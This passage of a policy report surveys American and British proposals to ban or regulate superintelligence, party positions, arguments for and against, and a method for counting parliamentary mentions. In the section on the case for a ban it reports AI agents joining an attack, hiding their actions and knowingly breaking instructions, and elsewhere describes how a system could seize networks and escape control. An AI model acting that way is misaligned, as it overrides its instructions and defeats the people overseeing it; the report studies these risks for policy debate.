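A developer that disliked these terms could refuse to sign. NIST could not then make an agreement to test the developer's model before release, though the bill would not stop NIST from testing it in other ways, such as after release. The government could still know less about the most secretive company's unreleased models than it does now. Most large developers might sign anyway, since refusing would look bad. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent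 AI* that the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

Two Democrats want to go further. In late September, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Ro Khanna of California was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties. In November, Casar proposed what he called a "skinny bill" on the same subject. In the interview that Reason cites, he said the country could not let self-improvement go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation". Both proposals are conditional bans, and they are narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill because they apply to only one route to superintelligence.

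Casar thought the short bill could "maybe even" win Republican votes, but his reported remarks do not explain why. Some evidence supports his view. Harrigan, who co-leads the monitoring bill, is a Republican. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, also a Republican, urged federal agencies in 2026 to evaluate AI that can improve itself, according to Leodex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*. Distrust of AI companies is also common among populists in both parties, according to SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. The bill's brevity might also help, because a Republican could vote for it without creating a new government department.

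But Harrigan and Banks asked for measurement and tests, and Banks wanted the tests to be voluntary. Neither is known to support a ban on self-improvement. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Casar will at least be better placed to try. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and meet the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, every week. But he has many other requests, and Semafor lists among his AI proposals a tax on the technology to pay for a jobs programme.

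### British proposals short of a ban

Lord Holmes's debate on 4 June 2026 was about whether Britain needs an AI law, and was not a stage of his own bill. His 2023 bill lapsed at the 2024 election, and it is unclear whether a later version is before the Lords. In the debate (transcript on Westminster Brief), he wanted a law based on broad principles such as transparency and accountability, with "AI responsible officers" in companies and labels for AI-generated work. The law would apply across the economy, with no special trigger for very powerful models.

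Another peer, almost certainly Lord Tarassenko, described a proposal closer to the American testing bills. His private member's bill, which was unsuccessful in the ballot, would have made the AI Security Institute an independent body set up by law. He said a future government could otherwise close it overnight. The institute would test models before and after release and could advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe or "should be banned in the UK". Ministers might then act on that advice by regulation, without a new Act. In January he had thought a moratorium unenforceable, but this plan could still lead to a ban on particular systems.

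Only two speakers used "superintelligence" or "superintelligent". One, a Labour peer who had joined ControlAI's campaign, wanted binding rules on developers. The other worried more about failures and sabotage of connected networks than about a machine takeover, which he treated as science fiction. Baroness Harding, who again asked for an inquiry like Warnock's, called banning the technology "a really bad idea".

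The minister defended regulating AI at the point of use and cited a planned bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. One peer warned that successful trials could lead ministers to set aside existing laws permanently. In September the government said it was exploring targeted action on the national security risks of AI, as an alternative to Sobel's ban. Searches found no published proposal, so its trigger and powers cannot yet be compared with those of the American bills.

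### Which measures attract both parties

| Measure | Sponsors | What it restricts or requires | When it applies | Mentions superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Republican and Democrat | Release without joining federal tests | Before release, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, with a definition |
| FRONTIER Act | Republican and Democrat | Audits; temporary suspension of a model | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Not in the summary |
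| AI Kill Switch Act | Democrat and Republican | A working means of shutdown; obedience to orders | Capability in advance, orders after an incident | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Republican | Reports within seven days | After dangerous activity | Not in the summary |
| H.R. 9914 / S. 5105 | Both parties in each chamber | Nothing; lets companies delay releases together | When they give notice | Not in the summary |
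| Data centre moratorium | Independent and Democrat | Building and upgrading AI data centres | At once | Yes, in the findings |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Democrat and Republican | Disclosure of AI's part in building a model | When a developer signs a testing agreement | No, but a press release does |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Democrat and Republican | Nothing; voluntary standards for AI agents | When NIST publishes them | Unknown |
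| Khanna's planned bill | Democrat | Self-improving AI | Until federal safeguards exist | Unknown |
| Casar's proposed bill | Democrat | Self-improving AI | Until people have better control | No text yet |
| Holmes's proposal (Britain) | Conservative | Broad duties on users and makers of AI | Unclear | Not in his speech |

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams noted that they did so on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban.

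Six of the eight narrower American bills have sponsors from both parties. The exceptions are Moran's reporting bill and the data centre moratorium, the only one of the eight that would stop a whole category of work at once. The two plans to forbid self-improvement have also been backed only by Democrats so far. Republicans seem willing to sponsor tests, reports and emergency powers, but not a general halt. But who sponsors a bill may matter as much as what it would do. Sanders is one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, and some Republicans might avoid any bill with his name on it.

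Bipartisan sponsorship also shows less support than it seems to. Members often look for a partner from the other party before introducing a bill, and one is enough to call it bipartisan. S. 2938 had only three sponsors among the 100 senators after about nine months. The bipartisan AI bills that have passed one or both chambers, according to Steptoe, cover other subjects, such as sexual deepfakes and help for small businesses. There is little sign yet that the narrower bills on loss of control are easier to pass than a ban, though they are easier to sponsor.

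Bills do not seem to need to avoid the word "superintelligence" to win Republican support, since Hawley's bill defines it, but avoiding it may help. The monitoring bill's text omits the word. Whitesides's press release on the bill has "Superintelligent AI" in its headline, but the one from the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), does not. The Kill Switch Act instead uses "loss-of-control scenario", a term that S. 2938 also defines. A law written this way can apply to a model that escapes next month, without anyone having to decide whether it is superintelligent.

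### Steps towards a ban or a replacement for one

In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American branch, called the Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said that the extinction risk from superintelligence needed more work. In Britain, Sobel had similarly backed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers six months before introducing his ban.

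There are practical reasons to agree with Leahy. A government that wanted to forbid AI self-improvement would need to know how much AI research happens without human review, and the monitoring bill would let NIST ask about this. The government would also need inspectors, technical staff and a list of companies to watch, which any of the stronger bills would help provide. S. 2938 explicitly calls for officials to report on how to prevent superintelligence.

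Others support the same bills because they want development to continue. Mark Beall, head of the AI Policy Network, said in the same press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expected developers with reliable controls to release products sooner. Moran said AI would keep advancing "and it should". Steinhauser, who wanted a more measured approach than the Sanders–Casar ban, warmly endorsed the Kill Switch Act.

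A narrow law could also make a ban harder to pass. Companies could cite their tests and audits as proof that the government already had the problem under control, and legislators who had voted for one AI safety law might not want to spend time on another. British ministers already cite the AI Security Institute's tests when peers ask for legislation. The FRONTIER Act would go further by limiting what states could do.

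The bills are consistent with both readings because their sponsors agree on the next step but disagree about where it should lead. The bills differ more clearly in their powers. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act could stop a company from training a dangerous model for at least 90 days, and a later Congress could extend that period. The monitoring bill could reveal that AI was building its successors with almost no human review, but it would not require anyone to stop.

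## Where parties and governments stand, and their arguments

Neither the British nor the American government supports a ban on superintelligence, and searches found no party at Westminster that has made one its official policy. Most members who want a ban speak only for themselves, so a party's front bench (its ministers or official spokespeople) is a better guide to how the party would vote.

### Why the British government refused

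Since Sobel introduced his bill, ministers have given several reasons for not legislating, and these are hard to reconcile. In September they rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). They argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still get it or build it elsewhere.

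At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. The minister argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

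The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually risk a lawsuit from the owner rather than prosecution. A company with enough licences could build a dangerous system without breaking copyright law. The infrastructure argument is better, but the government is working to make it untrue. In January, Baroness Lloyd told peers about five "AI growth zones" meant to speed up data centre construction (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

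On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026). He also rejected compulsory independent tests and pointed out that development is concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

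Companies sometimes hold products back because of local rules, as Meta and Apple did with some AI features in the European Union in 2024. That is a serious argument against compulsory tests for every model sold in Britain, but a weaker one against a ban on building superintelligence. If Narayan is right that nobody can build it in Britain, foreign companies would lose nothing from a ban and have no reason to withdraw. They would have more reason to object to the emergency directions in ControlAI's draft, which could restrict models already on sale.

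The government has also sought wider powers than Reynolds's remarks suggest. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers may want this power for emergencies rather than to test every model, but the proposal makes it hard for them to argue that British law has no role.

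### Burnham's four principles

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that humans must keep control of AI, relying heavily on the AI Security Institute's letter. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

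Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

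Burnham has not said whether the first principle would require developers to prove that people could control a system before they built it, or only to promise to keep people in control. If proof were required and nobody could provide it for superintelligence, the compact would amount to a conditional prohibition, whereas a promise would change little.

The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided another £500 million for advanced AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. So far, however, the government is only asking companies to be open. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that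 people in the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him they too were worried and someone needed to intervene.

### The other British parties

| Party | Front bench | Individual members |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Opposes Sobel's bill; wants international agreement on human control | Sobel wants a ban and Lord Hunt a moratorium; Lord Stevenson does not want to suppress superintelligence |
| Conservative | Opposes a one-sided moratorium; thinks rules must be global | Lords Fairfax and Goldsmith want a ban |
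| Liberal Democrat | Wants binding law before superintelligence arrives | Lord Strasburger wants a moratorium |
| Scottish National Party | No position found | Some signed the September letter |
| Plaid Cymru | No position found | Ben Lake called for a ban in December 2025 |
| Green | No position found | Baroness Bennett doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence |
| Reform UK | No position found | None found |

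The **Conservative** front bench takes the danger seriously but does not want Britain to act alone. Viscount Camrose, replying for the party on 8 January, said that AI was moving "far faster than anyone has expected", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). On 26 January a viscount, almost certainly Camrose, argued that rules on developing superintelligence would have to be global because research can happen almost anywhere (the Westminster Brief transcript omits speakers' names). Three days later Lord Markham, also speaking for the party, opposed a one-sided moratorium. The Conservative position is close to the Labour government's, and Burnham has credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with setting up the AI Security Institute.

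The **Liberal Democrats** are the closest of the three largest parties to supporting a ban. Lord Clement-Jones, their technology spokesman in the Lords, told ministers in January that "ahead of AGI or superintelligence" Britain needs binding legislation "with clear mandates, not advisory powers", as Parallel Parliament records. He has also joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal, launched at the United Nations, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree on how to build it safely and the public supports it. But he joined as an individual, and as party spokesman he calls for regulation rather than a ban.

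Plaid Cymru won only four Commons seats in 2024, so Lake's view carries more weight in the party than a Labour backbencher's would in Labour, but it is not evidence of official policy. The smaller parties may soon have to take a position because journalists have begun to ask how the parties differ on AI, as in PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

### Democrats, Republicans and the president

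The proposed American ban comes from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, and its sponsors present it as a matter of corporate power as well as safety. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, Politico, 2026) quotes Casar's complaint that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Earlier in the year, Casar said Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" on the side of working people. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) opens with a similar message, that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules. Casar leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but searches found no formal endorsement of the bill by the caucus.

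**Other Democrats** have been more cautious. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported in August that potential presidential candidates were avoiding Sanders's call for a pause, and that some strategists feared the party would be unprepared for the issue in 2028. A month later, several of them proposed regulation instead. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to Fortune. Representative Ro Khanna, who was planning his own ban on self-improving AI, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

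**Republicans** who worry about AI, such as Hawley and Moran, have proposed tests, incident reports and emergency powers. Searches found no Republican member of Congress who supports banning superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is not a member of Congress, attended an AI conference with Sanders in September and, like Sanders, opposes data centres.

**President Trump** sees AI mainly as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He had just decided to use "superintelligence" as a name for all AI, so he may not have meant a system that surpasses people. Later he sounded more open to some rules. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, according to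 Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which would include a federal department that licensed every advanced model.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They will then chair the committees and be able to subpoena documents from AI companies. A new version of the Sanders–Casar bill could get a hearing, and narrower bills could reach the floor. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

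However, the victory was not a vote for a ban. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. Few Democrats outside the progressive wing have backed a ban, so a Democratic majority does not mean there is a majority for one.

Trump can also veto any bill. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Democrats would therefore need many Republican votes to enact a ban over the president's objection. They have a better chance with a narrow measure, which they could attach to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

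The president also controls foreign negotiations and the agencies that would enforce a new law. Congress can hold hearings about a deal with China but cannot negotiate one. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so supporters of a full ban have good reason to concentrate on the next presidential election.

### The argument for a ban

Supporters put the case in different ways, but most versions have four steps:

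1. Somebody may build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to control it reliably.
3. If people lost control of it, they might never regain it.
4. Governments should therefore forbid it until somebody can show how to control it.

Supporting the first step does not require a confident forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Clement-Jones told the Lords in January that many experts expected it within five to ten years, while Lord Patel thought the timelines were long and uncertain. Burnham said in November that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". An international ban could take a decade to negotiate, so even someone who expects superintelligence in 15 years could accept this step.

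**The second step** rests partly on failures of control that have already happened. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Clement-Jones also cited Amodei's admission that people understand only 3% of how current systems work. That figure can only be a guess, since nobody knows how to measure such understanding, but it is striking coming from the head of a company that sells these systems.

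This evidence concerns systems much weaker than superintelligence. Supporters infer that control will get harder as systems become more capable. This is plausible because a more capable system would be better at hiding its behaviour, but research on control could also improve. Their inference is well supported as a claim about what people know now, and less well supported as a claim that control is impossible.

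The third step is the reason supporters will not rely on the usual method of learning from accidents. Strasburger described how a system with superhuman hacking skills could seize computer networks, power grids and banks, and so remove the means of stopping it. He told peers that "even a 1% risk" would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Sanders's comparisons with the Chernobyl disaster and a global pandemic support the argument less well, because the world recovered from both.

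The fourth step follows from the others only if a ban would reduce the danger without unacceptable downsides. Markham accepted that a risk of about 10% was "pretty significant" but still opposed a one-sided moratorium, because he thought it would help worse people build the system first. He and Strasburger disagree much more about who would obey a ban than about the danger.

The argument also supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If superintelligence should be banned because nobody can control it, the reason for the ban disappears once somebody can. Yet neither ControlAI's draft nor the American bill, as reported, includes a condition that would end the prohibition. Swante Scholz, one of the AI company employees who endorsed the American bill, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", which is closer to what the argument justifies. The sponsors could answer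 that companies would constantly press officials to declare a written condition met.

### Objections and replies

**A rival state would build it first.** Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" without removing the risks, because China would continue development.

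Supporters of a ban reply that no country would benefit from being first to build something that nobody can control. Hunt told the Lords that no country, "not even President Trump's US", has an interest in losing control of its infrastructure and military systems. That interest gives China a reason to agree to a ban but does not show that it will, so the argument supports an international ban better than a national one. If the United States has the large lead Trump claims, a national ban is a little easier to defend, because the country could pause for longer before China caught up.

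Clement-Jones overstated how quickly countries can agree when he said that every country signed the Montreal Protocol within two years. Fewer than 50 had signed by the 1988 deadline, and universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol also restricted chemicals for which industry could develop substitutes, though supporters of a ban would say that narrow AI is the substitute for superintelligence.

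**The world would lose medical and economic benefits.** Castro says more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. In the Lords, Patel cited research on how proteins cause or prevent disease, and also mentioned new sources of energy.

The usual reply is that a ban on superintelligence would leave useful AI alone. Patel's protein example supports this, since AlphaFold is a narrow system. Hunt has written that "we do not have to sacrifice growth by imposing sweeping regulations" and can instead limit regulation to the most powerful models. Clement-Jones adds that people will not adopt AI unless they trust that humans control it, so safety rules could help growth.

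These replies work much better for a ban on superintelligence alone than for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would also pause all advanced AI and may outlaw models already in use. Castro exaggerates when he describes the bill as banning "advances in artificial intelligence", but it would stop many of them for an unknown time. If a general model would have found a cure two years sooner, people would die because of the delay. Supporters have to argue that avoiding a small chance of everyone dying justifies those deaths. Many people would accept that argument for a short pause, but fewer would accept it for one lasting decades.

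**Some critics argue that the danger is speculative and distracts from present harms.** Castro contrasts AI's "tangible" benefits with dire risks that "remain speculative". On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* why legislators should panic when they could use existing laws. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because the companies are spending money so fast. Others see warnings of doom as advertising for the industry.

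The two suspicions about companies conflict. A company that uses warnings as advertising would not want anyone to act on them, while a company short of money might welcome an enforced pause. Some executives may have one of these motives, but that would not show that the warnings are false.

The complaint about distraction has more force, because legislators have little time. Breese describes ministers as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does, such as a false military intelligence report that could have led to fighting. Supporters can point out that escaped agents and cyberattacks are present harms too, and that Sanders has also addressed economic problems. In June he proposed a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock. But committees that take up superintelligence still have less time for other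 issues, such as children's use of chatbots.

**Some argue that a measured approach would be better than a ban.** Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supports a mandatory shutdown capability and an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Castro also wants testing and safety research to continue alongside development, though he is much less worried about the danger.

Supporters of a ban answer that tests and shutdown switches help only if people get a warning early enough to act, which depends on how fast AI improves. If it takes years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, regulators can tighten the rules as they learn. If AI does most of its own research, they might have only months, and legislatures rarely pass important laws that quickly. An advantage of Steinhauser's approach is that it could take effect sooner than a ban, because Republicans already sponsor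 parts of it.

### Why the division does not follow left and right

People support a ban for different reasons. Sanders distrusts large companies, while Fairfax, a Conservative, began his January debate with a warning from the security services. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines have wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and people can shut them down safely. Opponents also have different reasons. A Labour government wants AI to bring growth, and Trump wants to beat China. Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, has argued that democracies should embrace AI, describing the choice over the technology as one of "democrats against authoritarians", according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*.

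Party politics still matters. NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think AI's benefits outweighed their concerns. NatCen asked about uses such as police facial recognition, so the findings are little evidence of views on superintelligence, but they suggest that the British right is not naturally hostile to AI. In Congress, too, concern about superintelligence crosses party lines more than support for a ban does.

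### Where the coalition could break

One likely dispute is over who should own advanced AI. Sanders objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". People who mainly fear the oligarchs might accept a superintelligence controlled by a democratic government, but those who think nobody could control it would oppose it just as strongly as a private one. Many Republicans would reject public ownership for other reasons.

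An agreement with China could also divide the supporters. For both countries to be able to verify it, the agreement might require Chinese inspectors, or devices that China trusts, in American data centres. Nationalists who dislike AI companies might object to that more than to the companies. Progressives and populist conservatives could also disagree over a new federal department, or over taxes to help workers who lose their jobs.

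The British government has given Labour members an easier alternative to a ban, the Manchester Compact, which they can support while remaining loyal to Prime Minister Burnham. Until November they had to choose between Sobel's bill and ministers who barely acknowledged the danger. Some will see the compact as a first step towards a ban, but others may decide that Burnham has dealt with their concern, especially if the G20 reaches some agreement.

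## How to count attention in parliamentary records

Counting is a better guide to a parliament's interest in superintelligence than a few memorable speeches, which can make it seem that the whole parliament is talking about it. Anyone can do the counting, because parliaments publish nearly everything their members say in public. The hard part is deciding what to count. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes this kind of work as a craft that involves numerous decisions. Some of those decisions can double a total or change which members seem most interested.

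### Choosing the record, the period and the words

Hansard, the official British record, covers both chambers, Westminster Hall and Grand Committee. Select committees publish their transcripts separately. Leaving these transcripts out would miss the hearing at which Yampolskiy asked for a ban, but if they are included, members' words should be counted separately from witnesses'. The Congressional Record covers floor proceedings in the House and Senate, and also contains remarks that members submitted in writing but never delivered.

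The count should start at least a year before the first event of interest to establish a baseline. Because parliaments take long breaks, comparing January with the previous January is safer than comparing it with December.

The search should cover "superintelligence" and "superintelligent", their spellings with a hyphen or a space, and the abbreviation ASI. ASI should match only as a whole word in capitals, or the search will also find "Asia", "basis" and "easily". AGI and phrases such as "smarter than human" belong in a separate count, because speakers often use them for something less powerful than superintelligence.

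Somebody then has to read the matches to check which are genuine. If there are a few hundred, it is best to read them all. If there are thousands, a random sample of 200 is enough. If 170 of those are genuine, the total should be multiplied by 0.85. Reading some speeches on AI that the search did not find also helps, because they show which phrases it misses.

Software can do much of the counting. Officials add more than 500 pages of debate to the British record every day, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*. The ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI* describes a working system that tracks mentions of the Office for National Statistics. Each day a program searches new debates for the office's name or initials, and a language model then picks out each mention. The program cuts very long speeches into overlapping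 pieces so that the model has the text around each mention. The same design would work for superintelligence, as long as a person checked some of the model's output.

### How word counts go wrong

A count of the word "superintelligence" becomes misleading if the word changes meaning. This began to happen in the United States in September 2026, when Trump renamed AI "superintelligence" (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). He said his administration would also use the abbreviation SI (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

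Suppose members of Congress mention AI 1,000 times in a month and superintelligence, in the usual sense, 20 times. If a tenth of the references to AI switch to Trump's name for it, a search will find 120 mentions of superintelligence instead of 20, an apparent sixfold rise in interest even though nobody has said anything more about the subject. Any American count that runs past September 2026 therefore needs a person to check what each speaker meant. SI is no use as a search term at Westminster, where it already stands for "statutory instrument", a common type of secondary legislation.

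Drafting tools can also change the words members use. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* reports that Pimlico Journal found a sharp rise in the phrase "I rise to speak" in the parliamentary record, which it took as a sign of AI-written speeches. If many members ask the same chatbot for a speech on AI safety, a term the chatbot often uses could spread without any change in what the members care about.

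Missing some mentions can bias a count as well as shrink it. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026, a search of the speeches for "superintelligence" and "superintelligent" finds 22 mentions by seven peers. Adding "ASI" brings the total to 50 mentions by nine peers. The two additional peers, Lord Stevenson and Lord Patel, were both unsympathetic to a moratorium, so the narrower search would make the debate look more favourable to a moratorium than it was. It would also count one mention by Lord Strasburger instead of 11, because he defined the abbreviation at the start and used it after that.

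A search for "ASI" would return a false match in the same debate, where Baroness Neville-Jones is recorded as praising the "ASI Security Institute", which must mean the AI Security Institute. The transcript of the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025 uses the spelling "super-intelligence" in one place, which a simple search for "superintelligence" would miss. That search would find the word in a book title that Iqbal Mohamed gave when thanking the book's author, though this hardly counts as a mention of the subject.

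Some speakers discuss superintelligence without using any of the search terms. On 8 January Baroness Kidron spoke of AI systems "becoming more powerful than their human creators", and the Bishop of Hereford later referred to "super AI". No list of terms will find every mention, so counts from two periods are comparable only if they use the same list.

### Rate, breadth and concentration

**Rate** is the number of mentions per million words spoken:

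rate = mentions ÷ total words × 1,000,000

The word total should cover everything members said in the period, not only the debates on AI. The debate of 29 January was roughly 7,000 words long, so its rate was about 7,000 mentions per million words. That rate is so high only because the peers had met to discuss superintelligence.

Word counts measure attention better than speech counts. According to the Hansard Society, the number of contributions backbench MPs made per sitting day rose between 1979 and 2019, while the number of words spoken per hour stayed fairly stable. A subject's share of contributions could therefore fall even if MPs spent just as much time on it.

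**Breadth** is the share of sitting members who have used the term at least once:

breadth = members who used it ÷ all sitting members

A high rate with low breadth means a few members are doing most of the talking. Breadth can only rise as the period gets longer, so a breadth figure should always include the dates it covers.

**Concentration** measures how evenly the mentions are spread among the members who made them. It is calculated by squaring each speaker's share of the total mentions and adding up the squares. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

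If four members make 25, 5, 5 and 5 mentions, their shares of the 40 mentions are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The squares of these shares are about 0.391, 0.016, 0.016 and 0.016, which add up to 0.44. If 20 members make two mentions each, every share is 0.05, every square is 0.0025, and the sum is 0.05. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when one member makes all the mentions.

Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equally talkative members who would produce the same concentration, which is 2.3 for the first group and 20 for the second. A plain count of speakers would give four and 20, which would not show how far one member dominates the first group.

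### The British debates of December 2025 to February 2026

The table shows these measures for the three longest debates, using transcripts from Parallel Parliament and Hansard. A mention is any use of "superintelligence", "superintelligent" or "ASI" in a speech, however spelled. The figures exclude the book title, the misnamed institute and the wording of Lord Hunt's question on the order paper.

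| | 10 December, Commons | 8 January, Lords | 29 January, Lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who spoke | 20 | 13 | 11 |
| Members who used a term | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Mentions | 9 | 16 | 50 |
| Most by one member | 4 (Mohamed) | 7 (Fairfax) | 11 (Strasburger) |
| Concentration | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Equivalent number of equal speakers | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The numbers rise from one debate to the next, but this is not a trend. Much of the increase occurred because each debate's title was closer to the subject of superintelligence than the last.

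The 75 mentions came from 18 **distinct speakers**, four MPs and 14 peers. The four MPs were 0.6% of the 650 in the Commons, and the 14 peers were under 2% of the Lords, which had more than 800 members. The true figure for the Lords is a little higher because the table omits the shorter exchanges of 26 January and 3 February. Baroness Berger, for example, asked about superintelligence on 3 February. Concentration across the three debates was 0.08, equivalent to about 12 speakers with equal shares of the mentions, so no single member dominated.

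A mention can also be slight. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, used the word once, in a list of things she had "not got on to". Ministers replied to all three debates but made only one of the 75 mentions, when Lord Leong acknowledged that other peers had raised the subject.

The two longer Lords debates drew 22 different peers, and only Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones spoke in both. Across all four Lords exchanges, 27 peers made 39 appearances. At least eight spoke more than once, and Clement-Jones spoke in all four. This is fairly broad participation for one month, though the count includes peers who never used any of the terms.

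**Party spread.** The 18 members were five from Labour, three from the Conservatives, three from the Liberal Democrats, one from Plaid Cymru, one bishop and five with no party. Ten Labour MPs spoke in the December debate, but only Neil Duncan-Jordan used a search term, the abbreviation ASI. A search without it would have found no Labour MPs. The Liberal Democrats made 19 of the 75 mentions, about a quarter, but 18 of those came from Strasburger and Clement-Jones, so the total is weak evidence of attention across the party.

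The share of participants in a debate who had signed the ControlAI statement cannot be worked out reliably, because that requires the list of signatories as it stood on the day of the debate. The current list would also include anyone who signed afterwards, perhaps because of what they heard. On 8 January Lord Goldsmith said that "many in this Room today" had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. This suggests a high share, but he named nobody, and the ControlAI statement does not ask for a ban.

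A weaker substitute is the number of peers who acknowledged ControlAI's help. Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie did so on 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament, and Hunt and Foster did on 29 January. These four, out of 22 peers in the longer debates, made 19 of the 66 mentions. ControlAI's influence was probably larger than this count suggests, since members do not have to say who briefed them.

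Similar wording is another sign that speakers may not have raised a concern independently. Goldsmith warned against being "left scrambling for retroactive solutions". Three weeks later Foster said that Britain could not afford to be "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes". Foster may have borrowed the phrase from Goldsmith, or both may have taken it from the same briefing. They count as independent voices under all three measures, so anyone using a count to judge how widely a concern has spread should also look for repeated phrases.

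Calculating the full rate for these months requires the number of words spoken in both Houses, but searches found no published total. If the total were six million, an assumed figure, the 75 mentions would be 12.5 per million words.

There is too little material to extend the count through autumn 2026. Westminster Brief's searchable archive, *Hansard BETA* (2026), held 6,736 debates from 30 April 2025 to 11 September 2026, which includes the day of Sobel's speech but almost nothing after it. Ben Lake's planned November debate has no transcript to count. Sobel's speech alone would have a concentration of 1. Searches found no count of superintelligence in the Congressional Record or in Canada's debates.

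### Published studies of attention to AI

No published study appears to count superintelligence separately from AI. The largest study on AI, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), examines how parties talk about AI and work, using 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026.

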